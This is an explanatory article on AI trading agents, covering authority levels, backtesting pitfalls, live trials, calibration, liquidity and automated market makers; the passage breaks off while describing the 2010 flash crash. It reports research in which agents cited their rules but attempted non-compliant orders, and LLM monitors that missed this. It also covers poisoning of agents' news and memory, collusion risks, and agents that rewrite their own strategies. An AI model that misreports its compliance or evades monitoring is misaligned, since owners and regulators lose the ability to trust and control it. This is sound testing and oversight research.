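# AI agents that trade in financial markets: how they fail, how they can be overseen, and what a public ledger can show

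## What a trading agent is and how much it is allowed to do

A trading agent is an AI system that takes in information about a financial market and chooses which orders to place. Some agents manage a portfolio of shares on an ordinary exchange. Others offer to buy and sell throughout the day, or move assets on blockchains, where programs do much of the work that an exchange or a bank does elsewhere. Computers have traded automatically for decades, and the newer systems differ mainly in how much of the job they cover. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) uses this difference to separate algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance. In its account, early programs followed a fixed rule or made a single prediction, while an agent can gather information, interpret it, choose an action and monitor the result.

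Judging a trading agent requires knowing how it decides on an order and how far that order can get before a person can stop it. The two are independent, so a firm can give a crude program control of a whole account and tightly restrict a sophisticated model.

### Rules, rewards and language models

A rule-based algorithm carries out instructions that a programmer wrote. One classic rule buys a share when its average price over the past 20 days rises above its average over the past 100, and sells when it drops back below. Anyone who can read the code can work out what the program will do at any price. The program may still lose a lot of money, through a bug or because the rule suits the market badly, but it is not a trading agent, because the programmer chose its trades in advance.

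Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, does away with the written rule. The designer specifies what the program can observe (recent prices, say, and its own holdings), which orders it can place, and a reward, usually trading profit. For a single step the reward might be

reward = shares held × change in price − trading costs

so a program that holds 100 shares through a 5p rise, after paying £1 in costs, scores £4. Training replays thousands of market days, real or simulated, and adjusts the program's internal numbers so that orders leading to a higher total become more likely. Out comes a function from market data to orders. Nobody wrote it down and the numbers rarely make it legible, so people mostly learn what such a trader does by testing it.

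An LLM agent is built around a large language model, a model trained on text that can read news, reason in words and call tools. A tool is a program that the model can run by writing a request in a set format, for example to fetch a price, search the news or submit an order. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so other software gives it a memory by storing notes on past trades and adding the relevant ones to its input each time. The agent is the model, tools and memory together, so the same model with a different news feed or memory is a different agent and will probably make different trades.

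In practice, these kinds of agent overlap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning among the ways developers adapt LLM agents, and an LLM agent may pass its order to an ordinary rule-based program that splits it into small pieces. Some designs use several models, such as the research system TradingAgents, in which separate models act as analyst, trader and risk manager. The label "trading agent" is also used loosely. Of the 185 studies that *Agentic Trading* reviews, only 80 describe systems that output tradable actions and are evaluated on those actions in a real, simulated or historical market. The other 105 are background, including studies of models that only make predictions.

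### One cycle, from news to memory

A hypothetical agent has £50,000 to invest in British shares. Every half hour, it runs the loop of perception, memory, reasoning, execution and feedback that Xia and colleagues describe.

At 10:00 a timer starts the cycle. Software collects the agent's holdings, the latest prices and a news story reporting that a pump manufacturer, whose shares trade at about £10, has won a large contract. It also searches the memory store and finds a note from March, when the agent bought another company's shares on similar news and lost £40 as the price fell back. The software combines all this with the owner's standing instructions in one long text and passes it to the model.

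An inference is one run of a trained model on one input. The first inference weighs the contract against the March loss and ends with a request to see the current orders in the pump manufacturer's shares. A tool returns them, the software adds them to the text, and a second inference produces an order to buy 500 shares at no more than £10.05 each. The order system checks this against the owner's limits, translates it into the exchange's format and sends it. Moments later the exchange returns a fill, which is a notice that a trade has gone through. This fill is for 500 shares at an average price of £10.022. Software then writes the order, the model's stated reasons and the fill into memory, where a search may find them the next time a company wins a contract.

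The model was only part of what led to the order. If the news feed had run an hour late, or the memory search had missed the note from March, the same model could have placed a different order while working as designed. The stated reasons also may not be what produced the order. Xia and colleagues argue that keeping explanations faithful requires structured logs of each decision.

### Why the shares cost more than £10

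An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet taken up. At 10:00 the book for the pump manufacturer looked like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | £10.05 | 400 |
| Sell | £10.02 | 200 |
| Sell | £10.01 | 200 |
| Buy | £9.99 | 300 |
| Buy | £9.98 | 500 |

An order to buy takes the cheapest shares first. The agent bought 200 at £10.01, another 200 at £10.02 and the last 100 at £10.05, for a total of £5,011. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which people often quote as "the price", rose from £10.00 to £10.02 because the order used up the two cheapest offers to sell. That 2p rise is the order's price impact. An order for 100 shares would not have moved the midpoint.

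Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far. Much of it comes from market makers, which are firms or programs that post offers to buy and to sell and try to earn the gap between the two prices, here 2p a share. They risk the price falling after they buy, or trading with someone who knows more than they do, and they can withdraw their offers at a bad moment. Suppose the only shares for sale had been 50 at £10.01, 50 at £10.20 and 400 at £10.60. Without a price cap, the same 500 shares would have cost £5,250.50, about 5% above the midpoint. When buyers' offers disappear in the same way while many traders are selling, the market can suffer a flash crash, a steep fall in price that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

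### Trading on a public ledger

A blockchain, or public ledger, is a shared record of transactions that anyone can read and nobody can easily alter. Many computers hold copies of it. Each block of transactions contains a hash of the previous block, a short code that changes whenever that block's data changes. If someone edits an old entry, its block no longer matches the hash stored in the next one, and anyone can detect the change.

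An account on a ledger is an address, and spending from it requires a private key, which is a long secret number. A wallet is the software or device that stores the key and signs transactions with it. The computers that run the ledger check that the signature is valid and the balance is sufficient, but they cannot check who or what signed. An agent that holds the key to an ordinary wallet can therefore move everything in it, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

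A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that moves assets once its conditions hold. An automated market maker is a smart contract that quotes prices by formula instead of keeping an order book. It holds a pool of two assets, which depositors supply in return for fees, and the simplest common formula keeps the product of the two quantities constant:

x × y = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and $200,000 in a coin pegged to the dollar. The price is $2,000 a token, and k, the product of the two balances, is 20 million. A trader who removes 10 tokens must raise the dollar balance to about $222,222 to keep k constant, so they pay about $22,222 before fees, or $2,222 a token. The price for the next buyer then starts at about $2,469. Trades move the price here as they do in an order book, but a trader can compute the effect exactly in advance if nobody else trades first.

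Smart contracts cannot look up prices outside the ledger. A price oracle is a service that posts market prices to the ledger, where contracts can read them. If the oracle posts a wrong or stale price, every contract that relies on it acts on the error.

Lending contracts depend heavily on oracles. Suppose a borrower deposits 10 tokens worth $20,000 and borrows $14,000, and the contract caps the loan at 80% of the deposit's value. Once the token's oracle price falls below $1,750, the loan is over the cap, and the contract lets anyone repay some or all of the debt and take a matching part of the deposit at a discount. This is called forced liquidation, and the borrower gets no phone call or grace period. Liquidators often sell the tokens immediately, which lowers the price further and can push the next borrower over the cap.

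### Four levels of authority

An agent's authority is whatever the people and software around it let it do. The same model can be given any of four levels of authority, and the pump order illustrates how they differ.

An agent that *advises* writes that the shares look cheap after the contract, and a person decides whether to trade and enters the order. An agent that *proposes for approval* prepares the complete order, for 500 shares at up to £10.05, but a person must accept it before it is sent. Engineers call this approval step a human in the loop.

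An agent that *acts within limits* sends orders itself, within limits enforced by software outside the model. If the owner has capped any one holding at £6,000, the software allows the £5,011 purchase but blocks a second one like it, because that would take the holding over the cap. An agent that *acts freely* can trade with the whole account without approval.

The boundaries between these levels are not always clear. A £50,000 cap does not restrain an agent trading a £50,000 account, and a person who approves hundreds of orders an hour can hardly be reading them. The owner also has to decide separately whether an agent may change its own strategy code, update procedures or organisation, which Xia and colleagues call structural self-evolution. Such an agent could stay within every cap on its orders while rewriting the strategy that generates them.

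On a public ledger, how much a trading agent is allowed to do depends largely on the type of wallet it uses. An agent with the key to an ordinary wallet can do anything with its contents. Some wallets are smart contracts that can cap daily spending or require a second signature from a person.

### Where current use sits

The best recent evidence on financial firms comes from Britain. In October 2026 the central bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey of the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Some 196 firms replied and 105 answered the detailed questions about agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators' categories do not quite match the four levels above:

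| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% | Advises |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | Acts within limits |
| Act with conditional autonomy: certain actions need human approval | 22% | Between proposing for approval and acting within limits |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Acts freely, or nearly so |

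The shares overlap because one firm can run several agents. The shares are of firms, not of agents or money, so two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms.

Few of these agents trade. DIGIT reported that productivity and coding agents were the most widespread, and that no more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive jobs such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to in the coming year. The pattern looks similar worldwide. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, four of the five most common uses of AI in the industry are back-office functions.

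JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). A week later, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, for the trade publication Risk.net, that professional traders expect to keep their work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have a stake in that forecast, and a bank can change its rules quickly, but their view agrees with the survey as a description of late 2026.

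Other figures seem to conflict with this one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. That is about 58% of firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the gap may come from different definitions. If "autonomy" includes any action taken without a person's click, then most of the British firms whose agents execute actions within predefined rules would count too. Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn in *An agentic bank?* that claims of AI adoption deserve scepticism because the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting. A figure is usable only if it comes with a description of which actions the agent can take and who can block them.

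A firm that sets tight limits on an AI system may still know little about the system itself. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms rate as most important. 凤凰网 reported from the same survey that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. The firms assessed themselves, so their true understanding could well be lower.

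Robinhood, an American retail brokerage app, listed agentic trading among 17 new products when it presented its third-quarter results in October 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The company also runs its own public ledger, Robinhood Chain, which opened in July and has since carried more than $100 billion of trading on decentralised exchanges, which run on smart contracts. Neither fact shows how many agents are trading, because the product launch shows only that customers can delegate, and the $100 billion includes every trader on the chain, human or not. Agents are also hard to count from ledger data, because a valid signature looks the same whether a person, a fixed script or an LLM chose the transaction.

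In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also considered the problems that banks and brokers face when customers delegate to agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), some institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, and nobody has settled who is liable or who pays compensation when an automated transaction goes wrong. A firm that receives an order from an agent will need to establish which system sent it, whom that system represents and what authority it has.

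The committee judged that agentic AI still plays only a limited part in systemically important functions, those whose failure would damage the wider financial system. It expects that to change, and wants safeguards to grow along with the authority that firms give to agents. *The Mills Review*, an FCA document on AI, describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The committee added in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports a warning from Jonathan Hall, a committee member, that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Business Quarter reported that the committee also said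 widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even when every system operates as its owner intended.

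## Testing one agent before it handles money

A firm has to learn whether its agent can do its job before asking how the agent might affect a market. The usual first step is a backtest, in which software steps through past dates, shows the agent only the prices and news available on each date, and adds up what its orders would have earned. A backtest takes hours instead of months and risks no money, but it can greatly overstate how well the agent would perform.

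### Is the profit real?

Return alone can mislead, because an agent can raise it by taking bigger risks. Investors therefore often use the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (return − return on cash) ÷ volatility

Volatility here is the standard deviation of returns over a year, a measure of how far they swing around their average.

Suppose the owner of the £50,000 agent backtests it on 2023, and it gains 40% with a volatility of 20% while cash pays 4%, giving a Sharpe ratio of 1.8. The software withholds all news from after each simulated date. But the model inside the agent finished training in mid-2025, on text that included articles about which shares had soared in 2023 and why. The gain may therefore come from memorised information about those shares rather than skill at picking them.

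The owner reruns the test on the 12 months after training ended, and the return drops to 20% and the Sharpe ratio to 0.8. These figures leave out trading costs. The agent placed 1,000 orders of about £5,000, and each cost a £1 fee plus about £5 for buying slightly above the midpoint or selling slightly below it. The total, about £6,000 or 12% of the account, cuts the return to 8% and the Sharpe ratio to 0.2. A fund tracking the whole market made 10% that year.

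*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made the same before-and-after comparison with five published agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose almost equally in the two test periods, by 13.79% in mid-2021 and 13.35% in late 2024. In the later period the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

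Comparing one pair of periods cannot prove that memory was the cause, since the agents might have suited the 2021 market. Two further experiments make memory the more likely explanation. Li, Zeng and colleagues changed what the agents saw on important past dates, for instance by deleting a major event or replacing the price history with a random series. Depending on the agent, 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same. They also asked three models 2,000 questions about past prices and market events, and average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93% across question types.

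Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not work. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on overseeing trading agents, describes an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk, even when told to ignore later knowledge. Hiding names and dates is also unreliable, because models can work them out from small clues.

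It is safer to test only on dates after training ended, or to use a model trained only on older text. The second method also helps estimate how much skill remains without the leak. Ren and colleagues report one comparison in which a news-trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 with a model trained only on older text and 1.53 or 1.76 with unrestricted models. More than half of the apparent skill remained, so the size of the leak seems to depend heavily on the task.

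A backtest can also make an agent look better than it is if it covers only today's famous companies, because that leaves out the ones that failed. This is known as survivorship bias. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a test called FINSABER to remove it. They first reran an agent called FinMem on Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023, a period for which its published gain was 62%. Their rerun gained 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with a smaller version of that model. Both results still beat holding Tesla, which lost 20%.

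The advantage disappeared in a longer test, which covered more than 100 shares from 2004 to 2024. The shares came from the S&P 500 index of large American companies as it stood at the time, and included companies that later left the exchange. The table gives average Sharpe ratios for FinMem, for a second agent called FinAgent, and for buying and holding the shares.

| Test | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
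|---|---|---|---|
| Shares picked at random | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Shares that had recently risen | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Years when the market rose 20% or more | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Years when the market fell 20% or more | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

FinAgent earned more than buy and hold on the shares that had recently risen, 14% a year against 10%, so it would have passed a test that measured only returns. Li, Kim and colleagues did not remove the memory problem, but that strengthens their result, because GPT-4o had probably been trained on text about much of the period and the agents still lagged. Both agents are early designs, and newer ones may do better.

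A backtest should also come with a count of the versions that the developer tried and dropped, because each extra attempt is another chance to get a good result by luck. If a developer tries 20 worthless strategies, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Many published tests lack even the basics. Xia and colleagues examined 80 trading systems and found reports of a split that kept later data out of earlier decisions for 50 of them, controls for survivorship for 48, and trading costs for 47.

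### Does it trade well on live prices?

In a live trial, the agent can't rely on remembering the outcome, because nobody knows it yet. The trial can use imaginary money at real prices, which traders call paper trading, or a small real account.

In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded crypto perpetuals with real money. Perpetuals are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. Most of the models lost money over the short season, according to Ren and colleagues.

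*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with the same tools in three markets. The share trials ran from 1 October to 7 November 2025, and the crypto trial from 1 to 14 November.

| | US shares | Chinese shares | Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market benchmark | 1.87% | 1.65% | −14.30% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.56% | 1.31% | −14.80% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 3.11% | 0.84% | −15.30% |
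| GPT-5 | 1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |

Three models beat the benchmark in America, none in China and one in crypto. Fan and colleagues conclude that general intelligence does not automatically make a good trader, and that controlling risk is what carries over between markets. The first conclusion fits the numbers well. The ranking of the models is much weaker evidence, because the trial was short. MiniMax-M2's annual volatility in US shares was about 25%, or about 8.5% over 28 trading days. An agent with that volatility and no skill would finish more than 8.5 percentage points above or below its average return about a third of the time.

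Other trials also give unstable rankings. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran agents for 50 days on shares and on prediction markets, where people bet on events, and found that success in one did not carry over to the other. Ren and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost more than 30% on prediction markets.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a test's conclusion can change. It replays market data from after the models' training, so they mostly can't rely on remembered prices, even though the test isn't live. The first version, from October 2025, reported that most models failed to beat the benchmark of buying and holding. In the revised version, eight of 13 models beat it, although the abstract still states that most struggle to. The benchmark was low, since buying and holding the 20 large American shares in the test returned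 only 0.4% from March to June 2025.

Small changes to the set-up affected returns more than the differences between models did. Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, returned an average of 1.9% over three runs with 20 stocks, and the standard deviation was 1.7 points. It lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten, and lost 0.5% with 30. Every model trailed the benchmark when the market fell between January and April 2025, and beat it when the market rose from May to August. Chen and colleagues left out trading costs and the effect of limited liquidity, so even the narrow wins are probably overstated.

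A newer trial has the same problem. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (July 2026), ten models each started with $100,000 in April 2026 and traded mainly currencies at live prices for six weeks. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Alibaba's Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, whose earlier model had come first or second in two of the three *AI-Trader* markets. The release names Qwen as the winner in its main findings but credits Kimi with the strongest return in a later passage.

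How long would a convincing trial take? A rough rule is

years needed ≈ (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)²

where the Sharpe ratio is that of the agent's lead over its benchmark. A very good ratio of 1 takes four years to tell from luck, and 0.5 takes 16. Models do not last that long. Newer versions had replaced the DeepSeek, GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemini models from *AI-Trader* by the time the Hong Kong trial began about six months later.

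A live trial of a few weeks cannot establish that an agent is profitable, but it is still worth running because it quickly reveals other faults. Chen and colleagues found agents that miscalculated how many shares to buy or produced orders in the wrong format. HKU Business School recorded more than 1,000 trades in six weeks from each of three models, with no sign that trading more often increased returns. At £6 an order, 1,000 trades would cost £6,000, or 12% of the £50,000 agent's account.

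### Can its confidence set the size of a trade?

Many agents attach a confidence level to each prediction, and some use it to decide how much to buy. An agent is well calibrated if the events it rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Checking this requires a record of past predictions and their outcomes, which a live trial produces anyway.

The Brier score is a common way to grade a list of probability forecasts. It averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. An agent that is always 90% sure and right 60% of the time scores 0.33. If it had stated 60% each time for the same predictions, it would have scored 0.24.

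KalshiBench, a 2025 test by Lukas Nel, used prediction-market questions that settled after the models' training ended. According to Ren and colleagues' summary, every model was overconfident, extra reasoning made calibration worse, and only one model did better than always forecasting the outcome's overall frequency. In Alpha Arena, stated confidence did not track performance either.

Overconfidence becomes expensive when it sets the size of a position. Suppose an agent makes 20 bets in a row, each of which either doubles the stake or loses it. The Kelly rule, a formula from betting theory, gives the share of the account to stake if the aim is the fastest long-run growth:

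stake = 2 × probability of winning − 1

If the agent wins 55% of the time and knows it, it stakes 10% of the account on each bet. After 11 wins and nine losses, £50,000 has become about £55,300. If it wrongly believes that it wins 80% of the time, it stakes 60% on each bet, and the same 11 wins and nine losses leave about £2,300.

Share prices rarely go to zero, so real losses would usually be slower than this, though borrowing would speed them up. Ren and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether poor calibration loses money through position sizes, so for now the link is supported only by arithmetic. Even so, the owner can easily guard against it by setting position sizes from the agent's measured success rate, or fixing them in advance, and ignoring the agent's stated confidence until it has proved reasonably accurate. About 100 predictions at a given confidence level are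 enough to detect a large error. If an agent's 80% predictions come true only 60 times in 100, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

### Does bad data change its trades?

The earlier tests assume that the agent works from accurate information. But a news story may be false, a note in the agent's memory may be wrong, or its record of what it owns may not match the broker's.

Ordinary news can lead an agent to trade badly, even when nobody is attacking it. On 10 October 2025, when American technology shares fell sharply, DeepSeek-v3.1 found reports of new tariffs and cut its technology holdings from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%, which reduced its losses. Two weeks later, the same readiness to act on news led the model to miss a rise in Chinese shares. Fan and colleagues trace this mistake to a single news report of a "structural slow bull" (a long, gentle rise), which the model accepted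 without checking other sources.

In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered headlines on a single day, in ways that a human reader could easily miss, and measured the effect on a trading system's return for the year. Ren and colleagues report that the tampering reduced the return by 3.67 percentage points on average and 17.70 at worst. On a £50,000 account, that is about £1,800 and £8,900.

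Damage to an agent's own records can be worse. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) disturbed one part of an agent at a time, including its memory and its record of holdings. In the worst case that Ren and colleagues cite, the agent lost 61% and its account fell as far as 92% below its peak. Another disturbance left 99.98% of a portfolio in one position. The usual risk controls did not trigger, and bad memories persisted between sessions.

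The pump order from earlier shows how this can happen. The agent buys 500 shares for £5,011, but its record of holdings fails to update. Half an hour later, the record still shows no pump shares and the contract still looks promising, so the agent buys 500 more, and it may keep buying all day. Its reasoning could be sensible each time. The owner's £6,000 cap stops the second order only if the cap software checks the holding with the broker. If the software relies on the agent's own record, it won't block the order.

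To test for this, the owner can run the agent through the same trading day twice in a simulated account, once with correct data and once with an error in one source, and compare the orders. One pair of runs is not enough, because leading models sometimes make different decisions on identical data. If runs with correct data disagree with each other 10% of the time and with runs containing the error 35% of the time, the error probably accounts for most of the 35%.

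Comparing the agent's orders matters more than comparing its profits. Ren and colleagues found in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) that the median loss from a successful attack was zero, because the changed decision often lost no money. An owner who looked only at the account balance would have missed most of those attacks. Market data can also be the bad input. In *TraderBench* (2026), Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested agents on crypto prices with four increasing levels of simulated manipulation and concluded that current agents do not genuinely adapt to the market.

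### Does it obey its mandate?

A mandate is the set of rules an owner gives an agent, such as "buy only British shares, never borrow, and keep every holding under £6,000". Asking the agent about these rules is not a good way to test whether it will follow them.

ReguSim, a 2026 simulation of financial compliance by Luo, Jiang and colleagues, separately records what an agent writes, which order it attempts, whether the order system blocks that order, and what a monitor watching the market could see. Ren and colleagues report that agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not reliably place compliant orders. A tester who graded only the writing would therefore have passed some agents that attempted non-compliant orders.

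Using another language model as the monitor did not solve the problem. The monitors in ReguSim relied partly on names that revealed each agent's role. When the researchers removed the names, the monitors' detection scores fell by 8 to 18 points, and a simple detector trained on labelled examples did better.

A mandate test should therefore count forbidden orders, including those the order system blocks. It should also include situations where breaking a rule looks profitable, because keeping a rule shows little if the agent never had a reason to break it. For example, the pump manufacturer might win a second contract when the agent already holds £5,900 of its shares, or the best opportunity of the week might be in Germany.

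An agent that passes every test may still commit many breaches in real trading. If it places no forbidden order in 300 trials, its true rate of forbidden orders could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. An agent that decides every half hour while the London exchange is open makes about 4,300 decisions a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 43 forbidden orders. This estimate holds only if the trials resemble real trading, which is hardest to arrange for the rare days that matter most.

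An agent that obeys the rules can still be an unsafe investor. In PortBench, a 2026 portfolio test described by Ren and colleagues, models that followed every rule still had large losses under market stress. If the owner would object to losing 40% of the account, the mandate has to include a limit on losses.

### When an agent's wallet loses money

These tests matter most for an agent with its own crypto wallet, because nobody can reverse its transfers. Suppose such a wallet loses $20,000 in value overnight. The remedy depends on the cause, but the ledger shows valid signatures in every case.

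An agent may read prices and balances correctly and still buy a token that then falls. The loss is a model error if the trade was reckless, and an ordinary loss otherwise. Most of the real money lost in Alpha Arena was probably lost in one of these two ways. The relevant tests are backtests, live trials and calibration checks, and smaller positions limit the losses.

Alternatively, the agent may have acted on a false balance or a planted note in its memory. A better model might have been more suspicious, but the main fix is to the data. The owner has to correct the bad entry and find every later trade that relied on it. Otherwise the agent may repeat the mistake, as the persistent memories in *TradeTrap* suggest.

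If a thief copied the private key, passing every test would not have saved the money, because the thief could move it without the agent. The owner has to move whatever is left to a new wallet and find out how the thief got the key.

The agent's log helps the owner tell theft from bad data. If it contains no decision that matches the transfer, someone else probably used the key, unless the log is incomplete. If it does contain one, the owner can compare the data behind that decision with the broker's, exchange's or ledger's own records. The two are harder to tell apart when an intruder gets into the agent's control software and types in an instruction. The key never leaves the wallet and the agent signs the transfer itself, so the theft looks like a case of the agent acting on bad data.

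### When to test again

A pass applies only to the agent as it was on the day of the test. Ren and colleagues warn that companies that host models sometimes update them without notice, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now placing orders. A firm should repeat at least the data and mandate tests after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools. The agent's memory changes with every trade, which is a reason to repeat the tests on a schedule even when nobody has made any changes.

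Order size is another reason. In a simple backtest, the agent can buy any amount at the recorded price, because old prices cannot react to new orders. This does little harm when the agent buys 500 shares of a large company. But only 800 of the pump manufacturer's shares were on offer at £10.05 or less, so a backtest that let the agent buy 50,000 at £10.01 would include a trade that could not have happened.

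## Checking how an agent that supplies liquidity behaves in a shock

Recorded prices are even less useful for testing an agent that supplies liquidity, because the agent changes the prices other traders get if it withdraws. The owner needs to know how much the agent could lose in a sudden fall in prices, and how much worse it could make the fall for everyone else.

### What the agent decides

On an exchange, a market-making agent chooses the price and size of its offers and how many shares to hold. Suppose one offers to buy 300 shares of a company at £9.99 each and to sell 300 at £10.01. If it keeps buying and rarely sells, its holding grows, and it may lower both prices to attract buyers and put off sellers.

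The agent's basic loss comes from trading with people who know more than it does, which economists call adverse selection. If the pump manufacturer loses its big contract and the shares are now worth £9.50, a trader who sees the news first can sell the agent 300 shares at £9.99. The agent loses £147, as much as it earns by buying and reselling 7,350 shares at a gap of 2p. It can protect itself by widening the gap, making smaller offers or making none.

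In an automated market maker, a formula sets the price, and the agent decides how much to deposit and when to deposit or withdraw. Some pools also let the agent choose a price range, such as those in the third version of Uniswap, a large exchange that runs on smart contracts. The deposit earns fees only while the price is inside that range, and a narrower range earns more from each trade. The agent pays a fee to the ledger each time it changes the range.

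### What a depositor loses when the price moves

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ETH, the coin of the Ethereum ledger, and $3,000,000. Its rule, x × y = k, follows from one design choice: the price of a very small trade should equal the ratio of the two balances, y ÷ x, which here is $3,000. A trader who adds a tiny amount of ETH, dx, must then receive (y ÷ x) × dx dollars, so

dy/dx = −y/x

Only curves of the form x × y = k satisfy this at every point.

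At a price P, the pool therefore holds √(k/P) ETH and √(kP) dollars. Each side is worth √(kP), and the whole pool is worth 2√(kP). If the price changes to r times P, the pool becomes worth 2√(krP). Someone who had kept the original coins in a wallet would have (1 + r)√(kP). Dividing the first amount by the second gives the depositor's result relative to holding, before fees:

2√r ÷ (1 + r) − 1

A 20% fall in the price means r = 0.8 and a loss of about 0.6%. If the price halves or doubles, the loss is 5.7%. Depositors call this impermanent loss because it disappears if the price returns to where it started.

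After the 20% fall, the coins in the wallet would be worth $5,400,000 and the pool about $5,366,600. The $33,400 difference went to arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets. They sold the pool 118 ETH at an average of $2,683 each, when ETH was worth $2,400 elsewhere. This is adverse selection again, since the pool's price changes only when someone trades against the old one. With a 0.3% fee, the pool would need about $11 million of trading to earn the money back.

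Limiting the position to a price range increases both the earnings and the losses. If the same $6,000,000 covers only prices between $2,400 and $3,750, it earns about 9.5 times as much from a given price movement within the range, but a fall to $2,400 costs 5.9% relative to holding. *Improving DeFi Accessibility through Efficient Liquidity Provisioning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a position outside its range has converted entirely into the less valuable asset. Here, the position becomes 2,118 ETH, leaving no dollars to buy from the next seller, so the market has lost that liquidity even though nobody withdrew it.

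### How a sensible withdrawal makes a fall worse

Suppose an agent owns half of the original pool, with no price range, and expects a 20% fall. If it withdraws in time, it avoids about $16,700 of impermanent loss. Withdrawing is the right decision for its owner unless the agent expects to earn more than that in fees.

Other traders now face a thinner market. The table shows a trader selling 50 ETH and a loan that exceeds its cap if ETH falls below $2,550. If that happens, a liquidator sells 30 ETH of the borrower's deposit into the same pool.

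| | Price if the agent stays | Price if it withdraws first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| After the trader sells 50 ETH | $2,721 (down 9.3%) | $2,479 (down 17.4%) |
| After the liquidator sells 30 ETH | No liquidation | $2,229 (down 25.7%) |

One forced liquidation can already trigger another, and agents that withdraw liquidity strengthen this loop. When the price falls, or is expected to fall, the agent withdraws. The next sale then lowers the price more than it otherwise would and pushes a borrower over the cap. The borrower's forced sale lowers the price again, and another agent may withdraw. Jonathan Hall has warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, and this is one way they could do so.

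An oracle error can start the loop even if the market price hasn't fallen. If the oracle posts $2,500 while ETH still trades at $3,000, the loan goes over its cap and the liquidator's sale pushes the market price down. An agent that reads the same oracle may withdraw its liquidity at the same moment.

Normally arbitrageurs would soon buy the cheap ETH in this pool and sell it elsewhere, which would bring the price back up. They can't if the price has fallen everywhere, and a congested ledger may also stop them. When thousands of people want to trade at once, ledger fees rise and transactions take longer to go through. The borrower may be unable to add to the deposit in time, and an agent that decides to withdraw its liquidity may be unable to do so.

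### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used a program that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program therefore sold faster as trading volume rose.

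Volume was high despite a shortage of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second, began buying contracts and quickly reselling them to one another. The two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, called this a "hot potato" effect in their final report, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 pm. Arbitrageurs who bought the cheap futures sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

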